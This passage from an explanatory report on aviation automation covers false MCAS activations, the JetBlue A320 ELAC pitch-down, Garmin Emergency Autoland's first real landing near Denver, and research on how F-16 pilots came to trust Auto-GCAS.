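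The Lufthansa crew had to work out for themselves how to remove a hard limit. A pilot who does not know the flight control system's architecture would be unlikely to guess that turning off air data equipment makes the stick work normally. The 737's cutout switches were easier to find, and the Lion Air crew that recovered had a procedure for using them.

### The JetBlue pitch-down in 2025

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue Flight 1230, an Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark, suddenly pitched down at 35,000 feet in smooth air. Four flight attendants and 18 passengers had minor injuries. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, according to the NTSB's preliminary account, reproduced by the independent search site NTSB Reports (2025). The autopilot stayed on and corrected the flight path after four or five seconds, and the crew diverted to Tampa.

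The suspected cause was an elevator aileron computer, or ELAC, which converts commands from the stick or autopilot into movements of the control surfaces. JetBlue's fault report, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, identified the aircraft's second ELAC as the cause, and the airline replaced it. The computer seems to have moved the elevator without a command, and no one has reported that a protection function was responding to a false danger.

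Airbus (2025) announced on 28 November that intense solar radiation might corrupt data needed by the flight controls. It had traced the vulnerability to version L104 of the ELAC software. The same day, European and US regulators issued emergency orders requiring airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next flight. The only exception was for up to three flights without passengers to reach a repair base. In most cases the fix was to go back to the previous software.

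About 6,000 aircraft might have needed the change, and fewer than 100 were still waiting on 1 December, according to an Airbus (2025) update. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimated that about 550 of these were US-registered and that each would take three hours to change. The regulators acted after one event with minor injuries because, in the worst case, an uncommanded elevator movement could load the aircraft beyond its structural strength.

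The cause is still unproven. A single particle can flip a bit in a computer's memory from 0 to 1 or back, which engineers call a single event upset. SIDC points out that no burst of solar particles was under way at the time, so most specialists think a cosmic ray is a more likely cause than the Sun. Preliminary data in *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, from the French investigation agency BEA, indicate that the pitch-down probably happened while control was switching from one ELAC to another. Both explanations could be true, since corrupted data could have caused the switch.

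Passengers who have sued JetBlue and Airbus give a different account. Their complaint, described in AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*, alleges that JetBlue knew of a recurring fault during such switches across its fleet. No investigator has confirmed this.

Software can help protect a computer from radiation, as Daniels (2026) explains in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* Memory that corrects its own errors does not protect data inside the processor, so engineers usually have several computers do the same calculation and reject any result that differs from the majority. Software can add further protection. For the Airbus A380's landing gear, Daniels and his colleagues stored three copies of every critical value, and the program restored any copy that no longer matched. He suspects that L104 added a function without enough of these checks,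 but calls this a guess.

The NTSB investigation was still open when Daniels wrote in May 2026. In July, EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) replaced the emergency order and allowed airlines to install other approved versions of the computer. It still described the ELAC malfunction only as a "possible contributing factor".

### What separated recovery from loss

The table compares the six flights. It omits alerts because pilots received several misleading ones on all three 737 MAX flights and on Qantas 72.

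| Flight | When it began | Did it repeat? | What ended it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, day before the crash | After take-off | Yes | Cutout switches | Landed |
| Lion Air 610 | After take-off | More than 20 times | Nothing | 189 dead |
| Ethiopian 302 | After take-off | Yes | Cutout switches, but only for a time | 157 dead |
| Qantas 72 | Cruise, 37,000 feet | Once | False data came in short bursts | Over 100 injured; landed |
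| Lufthansa 1829 | Climb, about 31,000 feet | Continuous | Turning off air data equipment | Landed |
| JetBlue 1230 | Cruise, 35,000 feet | No | Autopilot corrected it | 22 minor injuries; landed |

Height is the most obvious difference. Lufthansa's crew lost 4,000 feet and had plenty left, while the same loss soon after take-off would probably have killed everyone on board. But height cannot explain why one Lion Air crew survived and the next did not, because both had the same aircraft and the same fault, which began at the same stage of flight.

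The cutout switches are the better explanation for that pair. Neither crew knew about MCAS, so recovery did not require knowing about it. A crew only needed to recognise that the stabilizer was moving by itself and to have a switch that stopped it, whatever the cause. The extra pilot may have helped, since he could watch the trim wheel while the other two flew and dealt with the alerts.

The Ethiopian crew had both the information and the switches, but the aircraft was already out of trim when they used them. A disconnect switch prevents further harm but doesn't reverse what the system has already done. It works best if the pilot uses it early, or can restore the aircraft to a normal state without the equipment the switch disables. If the aircraft's speed is rising, every second of delay also makes the manual alternative harder to use.

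Repeated MCAS activations made all of this worse. The pilots could correct a single activation, as the Lion Air captain did about 20 times, but each new one required another full correction while the crew were also trying to find out what was wrong. The Qantas crew had many false warnings too, but only two brief pitch-downs, and they had time to deal with the warnings afterwards. Competing alerts seem to be most dangerous when the automation keeps acting while the crew sort through them.

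Comparing these six flights cannot show how often automation acts wrongly or how often crews recover. Three of them involved the same defective function, and the others are well known because people were hurt or the aircraft lost a lot of height. The two crashes among the six therefore do not imply that a false activation has a one-in-three chance of killing everyone on board.

To calculate how often a fault occurs, we need to know how much flying was exposed to it. The ATSB found that the Qantas 72 pitch-down was the only known one of its kind in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the similar A340. Recoveries are harder to count. The captain's report after the flight from Bali was incomplete, so the engineers had no clear sign that the aircraft had repeatedly trimmed itself towards a dive. If a mechanic had happened to replace the sensor that night, few people outside the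 airline would ever have heard of the flight.

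## Automatic emergency landing with conscious pilots on board

The crews of those six flights were all conscious and could at least try to resist the faulty system or switch it off. Garmin designed Emergency Autoland for emergencies in which nobody on board can fly the aircraft. The idea came from a crash in October 1999, when a Learjet carrying the golfer Payne Stewart lost cabin pressure. Its two pilots did not answer controllers for nearly four hours, and the Learjet spun into the ground in South Dakota, killing all six people on board, as the trade publication The Air Current recounts.

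Autoland first landed an aircraft in a real emergency in December 2025. Both pilots were conscious and let it fly, although they had little influence over what it did and remained legally responsible for the flight.

### From the button to the runway

A pilot or passenger can start Autoland by pressing a button. The button is on the ceiling in a Cirrus and at the top of the instrument panel in an M600, another small private aircraft, according to EASA's *Emergency Autoland*. The FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview* describes two ways the system can also start by itself.

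Erratic flying is one way a conscious pilot can trigger Autoland. It first sets off ESP, Garmin's stability protection. AOPA's *hands off* gives the example of a pilot who keeps fighting ESP because they are disoriented in cloud. ESP then engages a levelling mode, and Autoland starts if nobody switches that mode off or responds when the system checks for a conscious pilot.

The other begins with a loss of cabin pressure. As Garmin points out, people at high altitude need a pressurised cabin or extra oxygen to survive. Emergency Descent Mode therefore takes the aircraft down to 15,000 feet, according to AVBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)*. The system then checks for a response and starts Autoland if there is none.

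The UK Civil Aviation Authority (2024) describes a delay that lets people cancel an accidental activation before the system takes control. Depending on the aircraft, the delay lasts up to 10 seconds after someone presses the button, and two minutes after an automatic start.

The autopilot and automatic throttle then hold the aircraft level at a steady speed, or make it climb if terrain is close, while the software chooses an airport. It compares airports up to 200 nautical miles away on factors including runways, wind and rain. Meanwhile, the displays switch to a simpler layout for passengers, with instructions such as to keep hands and feet away from the controls, according to Plane & Pilot's *The Garmin Autoland Activation Sequence*.

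The aircraft's transponder sends the emergency code 7700, and a synthetic voice broadcasts a Mayday call on the last frequency the pilot selected and on 121.5 MHz, which is reserved for emergencies. A 25-second pause gives controllers time to move other aircraft. A second message announces "pilot incapacitation", the aircraft's position, the chosen runway and the number of minutes until landing.

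If the aircraft needs more time to descend or slow down, it flies a holding pattern and extends its landing gear and flaps, according to AviationPros' *Garmin Revolutionizes the Aviation Industry with the First Autoland System*. It raises its nose just before touchdown to soften the landing, follows the centreline, brakes to a stop and shuts down its engines. Garmin began flight tests in 2014 and achieved its first fully automatic landing in early 2016. Crosswinds were particularly difficult because pilots correct for them by intuition, which is hard to turn into software.

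A pilot can cancel Autoland at any time with one press of the red autopilot disconnect button on the control yoke or the autopilot key on the panel.

### Why regulators accepted lower reliability

Airliners have long been able to land themselves in fog using Category III systems. These need two or three of each critical component, including autopilots, radar altimeters and navigation equipment, and work only at airports with suitable ground equipment. Garmin thought meeting these requirements would make its system too expensive for small aircraft, many of which also use small airports.

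Phil Straub, who runs Garmin's aviation division, told The Air Current that losing the crew is a "post-catastrophic" event, because by then the flight is unlikely to end well. A hypothetical automatic landing system that failed once in every hundred landings would still save 99 of 100 aircraft that had nobody to fly them, but that failure rate would be intolerable in an airliner that used the system whenever the runway was foggy.

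The FAA and EASA broadly accepted this reasoning, and Garmin received its first approval in 2020 after extensive flight tests and an analysis of how the system could fail. Neither Straub nor the FAA would tell The Air Current which requirements the regulators had relaxed, so pilots have no published figure for the chance that an automatic landing will fail.

That gap matters little to a passenger whose pilot is unconscious, because the passenger has no better option. But two healthy pilots in a working aircraft would almost always land safely by themselves, so a system that is good enough for an emergency could add risk. The flight manual supplement for the King Air B200, a small twin-engined turboprop, limits Autoland to "emergencies resulting from pilot incapacitation". The FAA says that partially incapacitated pilots may use it too.

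### The landing near Denver

On 20 December 2025, a King Air B200 took off from Aspen, Colorado, at 1:43 p.m. with two pilots and no passengers. As it climbed through 23,000 feet, the cabin suddenly lost pressure. The pilots put on their oxygen masks, and Emergency Descent Mode and Autoland engaged automatically, according to the operator, Buffalo River Aviation.

Tracking data in AOPA's *King Air autolands in Colorado* show the aircraft turning north-east and descending to 18,000 feet. It was still at that height over the mountains at 2:05 p.m., about 25 nautical miles from Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, which the software had selected. It descended in a wide circle near the airport and landed safely about 36 minutes after take-off. Both pilots walked off the aircraft without needing medical treatment.

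Chris Townsley, the operator's chief executive, said the crew had deliberately left the system on, in a statement quoted in AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation*. He cited cloud, mountains, ice forming on the aircraft, the unknown cause of the pressure loss, and the "binary (all-or-nothing)" way the emergency systems work. He said the pilots monitored the flight and were ready to take over if anything went wrong. Ryan, in *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision*, also reports the operator's account that the choice was deliberate.

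Townsley explains why the pilots left Autoland on, but not how it came to engage. According to the FAA, Autoland engages after an emergency descent only if nobody responds to the check. The two pilots were conscious and could have responded, so they may have decided to let Autoland start, or they may have been too busy to stop it.

An anonymous reader commenting under Ryan's report criticised the decision. The reader wrote that the system had kept the unpressurised aircraft at 18,000 feet for about ten minutes while it crossed a mountain range, when the crew could have turned west towards lower ground and descended much sooner. The reader also suggested that fear and poor training might have incapacitated the pilots even though they had enough oxygen. However, AVBrief lists Rocky Mountain as the flight's destination, so the crew may have been planning to cross those mountains anyway.

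The pilots' decision is hard to judge from its result because, as with the Airbus crews who left the autopilot on during TCAS advisories, a calm choice and a shocked failure to act produce the same flight path. The pilots had not spoken publicly when The Air Current published its account.

### What the crew could not do

Garmin expected passengers to be the likely users. Straub said one of the biggest worries was frantic passengers interfering with the controls, so the company gave them a touchscreen for talking to air traffic controllers, which also keeps their hands away from the yoke. Garmin spent less time on what a conscious pilot would want. The table shows how four features that suit an aircraft with no pilot affected this crew.

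| Feature | Use when nobody can fly | Effect on a conscious crew |
|---|---|---|
| The software controls the radio frequencies | Passengers do not have to tune a radio | The pilots said they could talk only on 121.5 MHz |
| The voice announces "pilot incapacitation" | Controllers know that they must clear the way | The message was false, and the pilots could not correct it on the tower's frequency |
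| The software picks the airport and route | Nobody has to know how to navigate | The pilots could accept the whole plan or cancel it |
| The aircraft cannot abandon a landing and try again | Controllers can clear the runway in advance | The pilots would have had to take over if something had blocked the runway |

Max Trescott, a pilot and podcaster who was flying nearby, recorded the King Air crew's remark about the radio. Another voice on the frequency replied that they could not switch unless they cancelled Autoland. A different pilot told AIN they had heard a few calls on 121.5 from someone who seemed to be wearing an oxygen mask. No human voice from the King Air reached the tower's frequency, so the controller treated it as an aircraft without a radio, cleared it to land on any runway and closed the airport to other traffic.

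The King Air's manual supplement gives only an outline of how Autoland works and does not mention that the system cannot abandon a landing. It contains little about how the system might fail during a real emergency. The Air Current could not establish whether any operator had formal training or procedures for pilots supervising Autoland.

Instead of leaving Autoland on or flying by hand, the crew could presumably have cancelled Autoland, switched the ordinary autopilot back on, chosen their own route and spoken to controllers normally. That would have meant setting up the aircraft again while wearing masks in icy cloud, the kind of extra work Townsley said they wanted to avoid.

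Garmin could reduce the problem by letting pilots use the radio or change the airport while Autoland continues to fly. But each option could add a mode, and a frightened pilot might then misunderstand what the system will do next. The present design is restrictive but simple, because Autoland is either flying the aircraft or off. Letting pilots retune the radio seems the easiest improvement, since it need not change how the aircraft flies.

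Straub said Garmin was learning from the event, and the company told The Air Current that it would look for improvements after each activation. The FAA opened an investigation and said its findings might lead to changes in training and procedures. The NTSB said it was collecting information to decide whether to investigate. Neither agency appears to have published findings.

According to *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026), this was still the only recorded activation outside tests and demonstrations by October 2026, although more than 2,500 aircraft carried the system. Autoland has therefore not yet rescued an aircraft whose pilots could not fly, which is the job regulators approved it for. One success is also little evidence of reliability, because a system that failed half the time would still have a 50% chance of landing safely on its first attempt.

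The number of recorded activations is some evidence that Autoland rarely takes over unnecessarily, though activations that pilots cancelled during the two-minute delay may not have been recorded. Its official purpose has not changed. *PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval* (Ryan, 2026), which covers the FAA and EASA's approval of Autoland for another aircraft in September 2026, still describes it as a system for pilot incapacitation.

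### Who answers for the flight

Under US rules, the pilot in command is directly responsible for the aircraft and has final authority over it. In an emergency, the pilot may break any rule to the extent the emergency requires. Buffalo River Aviation relied on this power to justify leaving Autoland on. The power probably covers the crew even if the manual did not allow them to use the system.

Permission to use Autoland does not settle who is to blame if it fails. Anna Dietrich, a consultant on aviation autonomy and certification, distinguishes responsibility for a task from accountability for the result, which only a person or an organisation can bear, even when a machine performs the task. The Air Current judged that, had the landing gone wrong, the pilots would almost certainly have been blamed for using Autoland, whether or not they had the information they needed to supervise it.

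Townsley's assurance that the pilots were ready to take over is hard to rely on for the last part of the flight. An aircraft on a typical approach at 110 knots descends about 10 feet per second. During a four-second delay, like that of the surprised pilots in Landman's stall experiment, it would descend the last 40 feet to the runway. A pilot watching closely might react faster, but would need to know what a failing automatic landing looks like, and the manual hardly covers that.

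The pilots could reasonably be held accountable for deciding to leave the system on at 18,000 feet, where they had minutes to think and could cancel it with one press. It would be much harder to blame them for a sudden fault just above the runway. Garmin and the regulators chose the reliability standard and the contents of the manual, so they should bear at least part of the responsibility for such a fault.

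Reliable Robotics is developing an autopilot for every phase of flight from taxiing to landing. Its first version is for the Cessna Caravan, a small utility aircraft, with a pilot on board. The company later plans to move that pilot to the ground, where they would still be accountable for the flight. Brandon Suarez, a vice president, says the company is starting by asking what information and capability a person must have before anyone can hold them accountable. Because the system is for normal use, the company intends it to meet the existing standards for automatic landing that Garmin's system did not have to meet in full.

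### Taking people out of the loop

Many researchers would prefer to avoid supervision altogether. Dietrich calls automating every task needed to perform a function "vertically applied automation", and argues that it is generally safer because it reduces or eliminates errors in the interaction between person and machine. Her examples include autopilots that disconnect with little warning and mode confusion, which likely caused a 1992 Airbus A320 crash in France that killed 87 people.

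Engine control shows that automation can work without the pilot supervising it. On many aircraft, a computer manages fuel flow and other engine settings more consistently than a person could. The pilot requests power and leaves those settings to the computer.

Autoland also automates a complete function, but one that is much harder to separate from the rest of the flight. The aircraft has to share the sky and the runway with others, so controllers have to understand what it will do and move traffic, even if everyone on board is unconscious. Conscious pilots still have a disconnect button, so they have to keep deciding whether to press it.

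Removing the off button would exclude the pilots from control more completely, but it would also leave them unable to intervene if the system failed. The crews that recovered from false MCAS activations and from the faulty Airbus protection did so by disabling equipment. It would be unwise to remove the off button from a system held to a lower reliability standard than an airliner's.

Dietrich's argument therefore holds for the situation Garmin designed for, an aircraft with nobody able to intervene. It is weaker for the flight near Denver, where the pilots were conscious and in their seats but the system was designed without a role for them. Designers cannot prevent conscious pilots from using the system by writing "incapacitation only" in a manual, because a pilot's emergency authority overrides that restriction.

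Conscious pilots may well choose Autoland more often in future. The Air Current compares Autoland with the whole-aircraft parachute that Cirrus introduced in 1998. Some pilots have been criticised by others for using the parachute when they might have been able to land, but its use is now accepted, and Cirrus credits it with saving 270 lives. If Autoland follows the same course, its typical users may be stressed pilots who could have landed without it. Regulators would then have to ask whether a standard they chose for aircraft that no one on board could land is good enough for these pilots.

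### When the pilot is the danger

A system that lands an aircraft without its pilots might also seem useful against a pilot who wants to crash it. On 30 September 2026, a co-pilot on flydubai flight 1073 from Dubai to Tel Aviv attacked the captain with an axe, allegedly trying to crash the aircraft. It fell 16,000 feet in 30 seconds, according to *Airline chiefs say can't fully guard against rogue pilots after flydubai attack* (Payne and Plucinska, 2026). Passengers eventually overpowered the co-pilot, and the aircraft landed in Saudi Arabia. *What the Flydubai Incident Reveals About When a Pilot Becomes the Threat* (Kluger, 2026) notes that the attack also renewed concern about locked, reinforced cockpit doors, which keep attackers out but can also keep help out.

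Boeing is considering automated safeguards for its next generation of aircraft that would make accidental and deliberate crashes less likely, according to *WSJ* (2026), the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ's summary of a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources. Pilots would keep final authority. Boeing declined to discuss deliberate crashes with the newspaper. In 2006 it patented a system that would disable the pilots' controls during a hijacking and fly the aircraft automatically under remote control, but manufacturers never fitted such systems to airliners because of the risk of hacking.

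Autoland in its present form would offer little protection, since an attacker could cancel it with one press. A system that stopped a determined pilot would have to ignore the cockpit controls, and perhaps the switches and circuit breakers too. It would also have to recognise an attack, and a steep dive could be either an attempt to crash or an emergency descent after a loss of cabin pressure. If the captain and co-pilot are fighting over the controls, locking both out is safe only if the aircraft can reliably finish the flight on its own.

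A stressed pilot who wants to land safely can accept the system's help, or override it if its assessment of the danger is wrong, whereas an attacker would use the override to defeat the protection. Some protection could help in both cases, such as an automatic pull-up that is hard to cancel by accident. But even if regulators decided that a lockout's protection against murder was worth its risks, the much larger number of pilots who are only frightened or confused would be unable to stop its false activations.

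## How pilots gain and lose trust in automatic protection

Pilots can override or switch off most automatic protection, so it helps them only if they are willing to leave it on and let it act. *Trust Research in AFRL* (Lyons, 2021), an Air Force Research Laboratory presentation, reports that soon after Auto-GCAS entered service, some F-16 units flew with it switched off. Two years later, nearly every pilot Lyons's team questioned trusted it. Most of what researchers know about trust in automatic takeovers comes from studies of that change.

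### Trust and reliance

Lee and See (2004) define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour, such as leaving a system on or letting it finish a manoeuvre. A pilot's reliance can differ from their trust. A pilot may trust a system but switch it off because the squadron requires it, or distrust it but not bother to switch it off.

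Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, distinguished misuse, which is relying on automation too much, from disuse, which is neglecting or underusing it. They found that disuse commonly results from false alarms. Lee and See proposed calibrated trust as the remedy for both.

These ideas come mainly from automation that people choose to use and then have to monitor. A system that takes over by itself needs no monitoring to work, so misuse and disuse look a little different:

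| | Before an emergency | While the system is acting |
|---|---|---|
| Too much reliance | Flying lower, or checking the altitude less, because the system is there | Leaving a faulty system in control |
| Too little reliance | Switching the system off | Fighting a correct recovery |

The Tyumen crew who overpowered their stick pusher are an example of the bottom right-hand corner. An unconscious pilot cannot fight a recovery, so the only decision that matters is the earlier one to leave the system on.

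Failing to use ordinary automation can also be deadly. *Distrust of Automation* (2021), an air safety presentation, discusses the crash of a US Army Black Hawk helicopter that killed seven Marines and four Louisiana National Guardsmen, and raises the question of why there was such reluctance to use the automation.

### Test pilots before Auto-GCAS entered service

Fighter pilots fiercely resisted Auto-GCAS during its development, according to the same presentation. Air University's *Performance wing team researches human machine trust* says pilots at first disliked the idea of a system taking full control of their aircraft.

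*Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, a study of 15 experimental test pilots by Koltai, Ho and colleagues, was published in 2014, shortly before Auto-GCAS entered service. All the pilots had flown with it at least once, and half had worked with it for at least two and a half years. The pilots filled in a questionnaire and gave interviews, and the researchers watched test missions and joined the pilots at meals and conferences.

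Eleven of the pilots marked their trust on a graph with the system's capability along the bottom and trust up the side, so that the two matched on the diagonal. They tended to place their initial trust below the diagonal and their later trust much closer to it, but still slightly below. They called this remaining doubt healthy scepticism and said they had learned it in training. But the pilots estimated the system's capability themselves and marked their initial trust from memory. The graph can therefore show that their trust came close to matching their opinion of the system, but not whether that opinion was correct.

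The pilots also rated, on a ten-point scale, the highest level of automation they would accept. Most (64%) chose level 7, at which the computer does the whole job and then tells the human what it did. Pilots with the least experience of Auto-GCAS gave the lowest ratings. Niedober and colleagues asked 15 of the system's engineers the same question, and 80% chose level 7. When the engineers guessed what pilots would choose, level 7 was again the most common answer, at 46%. The researchers took this as a sign that the engineers understood the pilots well, but the evidence seems weak because fewer than half guessed level 7.

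Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, found that the most important factor in the test pilots' trust was that the system did not interrupt them unnecessarily. Pilots told Koltai and colleagues that it never pulled up sooner than they would have done. They also liked the manoeuvre because they had been trained to recover in the same way. A familiar manoeuvre gives a pilot who is already surprised by the takeover less to work out.

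Two chevrons on the head-up display also helped. They move in from the sides as the aircraft approaches the point of automatic recovery, and they meet when the recovery begins. They let the pilot see a takeover coming and pull up first if there is time, but they also show how much lower the pilot can go. The test pilots disagreed sharply about the default setting. Most of those who tested the system during development wanted the chevrons off by default, while most of those who tested it for operational use wanted them on.

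The worry about misuse had some basis. Three of the 15 test pilots said that having Auto-GCAS would change the way pilots fly, and one said he was more comfortable flying low because of it. A simple calculation gives an idea of how much this matters. If the system prevents 98% of collisions, and pilots get into danger *k* times as often because they have it, then:

*collisions with the system* = *k* × 0.02 × *collisions without it*

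If a system prevents 98% of collisions, pilots who got into danger twice as often would still have only 4% as many collisions as before. They would have to get into danger 50 times as often to cancel the benefit. If the system prevented only half of collisions, getting into danger twice as often would be enough to cancel it. The calculation assumes that the system works as well in the new dangers as in the old ones, which is optimistic because the 98% refers to the kinds of accident that pilots had before they had the system.

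Many of the pilots' attitudes had little to do with how well Auto-GCAS worked. Some people in the Air Force believed that collisions with the ground weed out weak pilots, and that a good pilot would not need the system. Nearly every test pilot mentioned a colleague who had died in such a collision, but they tended to describe Auto-GCAS as something that would help other pilots. They said they would be more likely to trust a new system if a fellow pilot, rather than a manager or an engineer, presented it.

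There were also false rumours. Some people said that Auto-GCAS did not work, citing crashes of aircraft that did not have it. Others thought they had flown with it when they had flown with a different system. Koltai and colleagues blame the confusion partly on the military's heavy use of acronyms, and suspect that opponents of the system may have spread some of the rumours.

The researchers acknowledge that the test pilots were likely to judge the system favourably because, unlike the squadron pilots, they had helped to develop it.

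### Three years with squadron pilots

The researchers next studied those squadron pilots. Wright-Patterson AFB's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* describes the plan for a four-year field study of how operational pilots' trust developed. Lyons later summarised the results from three rounds of surveys and interviews between 2015 and 2018.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
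| Pilots surveyed | 142 | 100 | 77 |
| Pilots interviewed | 168 | 131 | 103 |
| Had experienced an activation | About 10% | About 20% | About 34% |
| Trust | Highly variable, moderate at best | Moderate to high | Very high and nearly universal |

In the first year, pilots knew little about the system, and early errors added to their uncertainty. Some units turned it off for formation flying. In the survey, pilots' trust was related to how well they thought the system performed, how useful they found it, and how strongly they expected automation in general to be perfect.

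*A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports on the first year's interviews. The researchers judged that most pilots trusted the system appropriately. As with the test pilots, healthy scepticism and news of lives saved both played a part. Pilots also tended to blame faults on hardware, so they could keep trusting the system as a whole. The researchers had not expected to find that the chevrons might change how pilots flew on operations, although the test pilots had argued about this. By the third year, according to Lyons, pilots were using the chevrons in training and operations for strafing, which means diving to fire the aircraft's gun at a ground target.

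Trust rose most noticeably after a student's rescue in the second year, because there was a video of it. By the third year the video had become "kind of legendary", as Lyons puts it. Pilots had also become more familiar with the manoeuvre, because instructors had them start recoveries themselves during training. This let them learn what a takeover felt like without coming within seconds of hitting the ground.

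By the third year, about two thirds of the pilots had never experienced an activation. Most of them must have based their trust on training, explanations and other people's stories. Those stories were true but overrepresented the system's successes, because a pilot it saves can describe the event to the squadron and show the recording, while a pilot it fails to save usually cannot.

The figures have weaknesses too. The number of respondents fell by nearly half, and if sceptical pilots were more likely to drop out, trust would have appeared to rise even if nobody had changed their mind. There was no comparison group. The researchers also passed their findings to the engineers, who used them to improve the system, so by the third year pilots were judging a somewhat better system. Still, a rise from moderate trust to near unanimity is large, and it fits what happened in the squadrons, where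 Auto-GCAS became part of the training curriculum.

Two further analyses used the first survey of 142 pilots, so they add no new pilots to the evidence. *Applications of the Technology Acceptance Model* (Richardson, 2017) and *Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors* (2019) tested a general model of why people adopt new technology. In this model, people use a system if they find it useful, and are more likely to find it useful if it is easy to use. The 2019 paper found a strong relationship between usefulness and use, but only a medium-sized one between ease of use and usefulness, which is plausible for a system that needs almost no operating. However, the pilots reported their use and their opinions in the same questionnaire, and people like to give consistent answers, so the relationship between usefulness and use may be overstated.

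When Lyons and colleagues compared novice and experienced F-16 pilots in 2017, both groups trusted Auto-GCAS about equally. Test pilots had predicted that younger colleagues, who had grown up with computers, would accept it more easily. The novices did, however, report more potential for complacency. If they are more prone to it, a squadron could need to warn its newest pilots against relying on the system too much, even when its average level of trust is right.

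### Why most alarms can be false

Pilots put such weight on unnecessary activations partly because a good detector can still produce a great many of them. The reason is that real danger is rare. If danger occurs on a share *p* of flights, the system detects it with probability *h*, and it activates on a share *f* of safe flights, then:

*share of alarms that are real* = *p* × *h* / (*p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

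Suppose a fleet makes 10 million flights, and 100 of them would end in a collision with the ground unless something intervened. A sensitive system catches 99 of the 100 and gives a false alarm on one in a thousand safe flights. That is about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1% of its alarms are real. The table compares this system with two less sensitive ones. All the figures here and in the table are invented.

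| False alarms on safe flights | Collisions detected, out of 100 | Number of false alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 80 | 10 | 89% |

In this example, a pilot who makes 20,000 flights in a career with the sensitive system gets about 20 false alarms, and fewer than one pilot in five ever encounters the real danger. Most pilots would therefore retire having experienced only false alarms from the system, and it would be reasonable for them to distrust it. The video of the student's rescue had such an effect partly because it gave F-16 pilots evidence that very few of them would ever get from their own flying.

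The sensitive system prevents the most collisions, so switching it off would be a mistake if its false alarms did no harm. But pilots may not keep it on. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) describes the "cry-wolf effect", in which people who get many false alarms begin to ignore the automation's advice. It cites Sorkin and Woods, who showed that a person with an alarm may do better than a person alone only if the false alarm rate is fairly low. The system in the bottom row detects fewer collisions but might save more aircraft, because pilots would leave it on.

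Auto-GCAS avoids part of this trade-off by acting so late that hardly any pilot still heading for the ground is about to pull up. The civil version that LeClair and colleagues propose acts earlier, and their goal is one nuisance activation per thousand hours. If an aircraft would otherwise hit the ground once in 100,000 hours, that goal would still allow 100 nuisance activations for every collision.

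### False alarms and missed dangers

A system can also fail by not warning of danger. Researchers distinguish between compliance, which means that a pilot acts when an alarm sounds, and reliance in a narrower sense, which means that the pilot feels safe to attend to other things when it is silent. One might expect false alarms to damage only compliance and missed dangers to damage only reliance.

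In 2007, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested how an aid's errors affect people's reliance on it. They had 32 students keep a target on track while an imperfect aid helped them watch for system failures. When the aid missed failures, the students seemed only to rely less on its silence. When it gave false alarms, they relied less on its silence and also responded less to its alarms, and their overall performance suffered more than it did with misses. This is probably because people notice a false alarm at once and conclude that the whole aid is poor.

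The students had little at stake and were responding to alarms, whereas a takeover system acts without waiting for the pilot. But the difference between the two errors' effects on trust is probably greater in a cockpit, because pilots remember unwanted pull-ups but may not survive a missed danger to learn from it. This supports the Auto-GCAS engineers' decision to put avoiding interference ahead of avoiding collisions, at least as a way of gaining trust. It also makes pilots' trust a poor measure of how often a system fails to act.

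### After a failure

The Dutch survey of automation surprises found that trust does not always fall when automation does something unwanted. The F-16 pilots reacted similarly to Auto-GCAS's early errors. According to Lyons, their trust depended most on what they thought had caused an error and whether they had technical information about it. A new source of nuisance activations worried pilots in the second year, but trust was very high in the third. By then the pilots could understand and predict the problem, had some control over the system, and knew that a fix was coming.

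An experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) suggests that explanations can have this effect. Participants looked for a camouflaged soldier in photographs with the help of an automated aid. After seeing the aid make errors, they distrusted it even if it was reliable, unless they had been told why it might err. Given an explanation, they trusted and relied on it more, even when that trust was unwarranted.

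The same caution applies to blaming hardware. If a broken part caused the error, a mechanic can replace it and the pilot has no reason to distrust other aircraft. But a hardware fault can also expose a design flaw. The Lion Air aircraft had a faulty sensor, but MCAS depended on a single sensor on every 737 MAX, so anyone who blamed only the faulty part would have kept trusting the other aircraft too much.

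The F-16 pilots' experience is a limited guide to how airline pilots came to regard the 737 MAX. The F-16 pilots had heard about Auto-GCAS before they flew with it and knew it had saved colleagues. Most 737 pilots probably learned of MCAS only because of a crash, so they had little trust in it to lose. They did have reason to doubt the manufacturer, which had left MCAS out of the manuals, and the regulator, which had approved it. Better sensors and a simulator session address the system itself, but they do less to assure pilots that the manuals for the next aircraft will be complete.

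Distrust might also spread from one system to another. Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark (2013) reported such "contagion effects" in a simulated aviation task. But in a more recent study of fighter pilots working with groups of drones, one unreliable drone increased the pilots' workload without reducing their trust in similar drones, according to PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*. Lyons, who worked on the study, said the result needed replication. The pilots could see which drone was at fault, which may have made it easier to keep trusting the others. When several warnings sound at once on a flight deck, it is much harder to tell which system is wrong.

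### Whether trust predicts what pilots do

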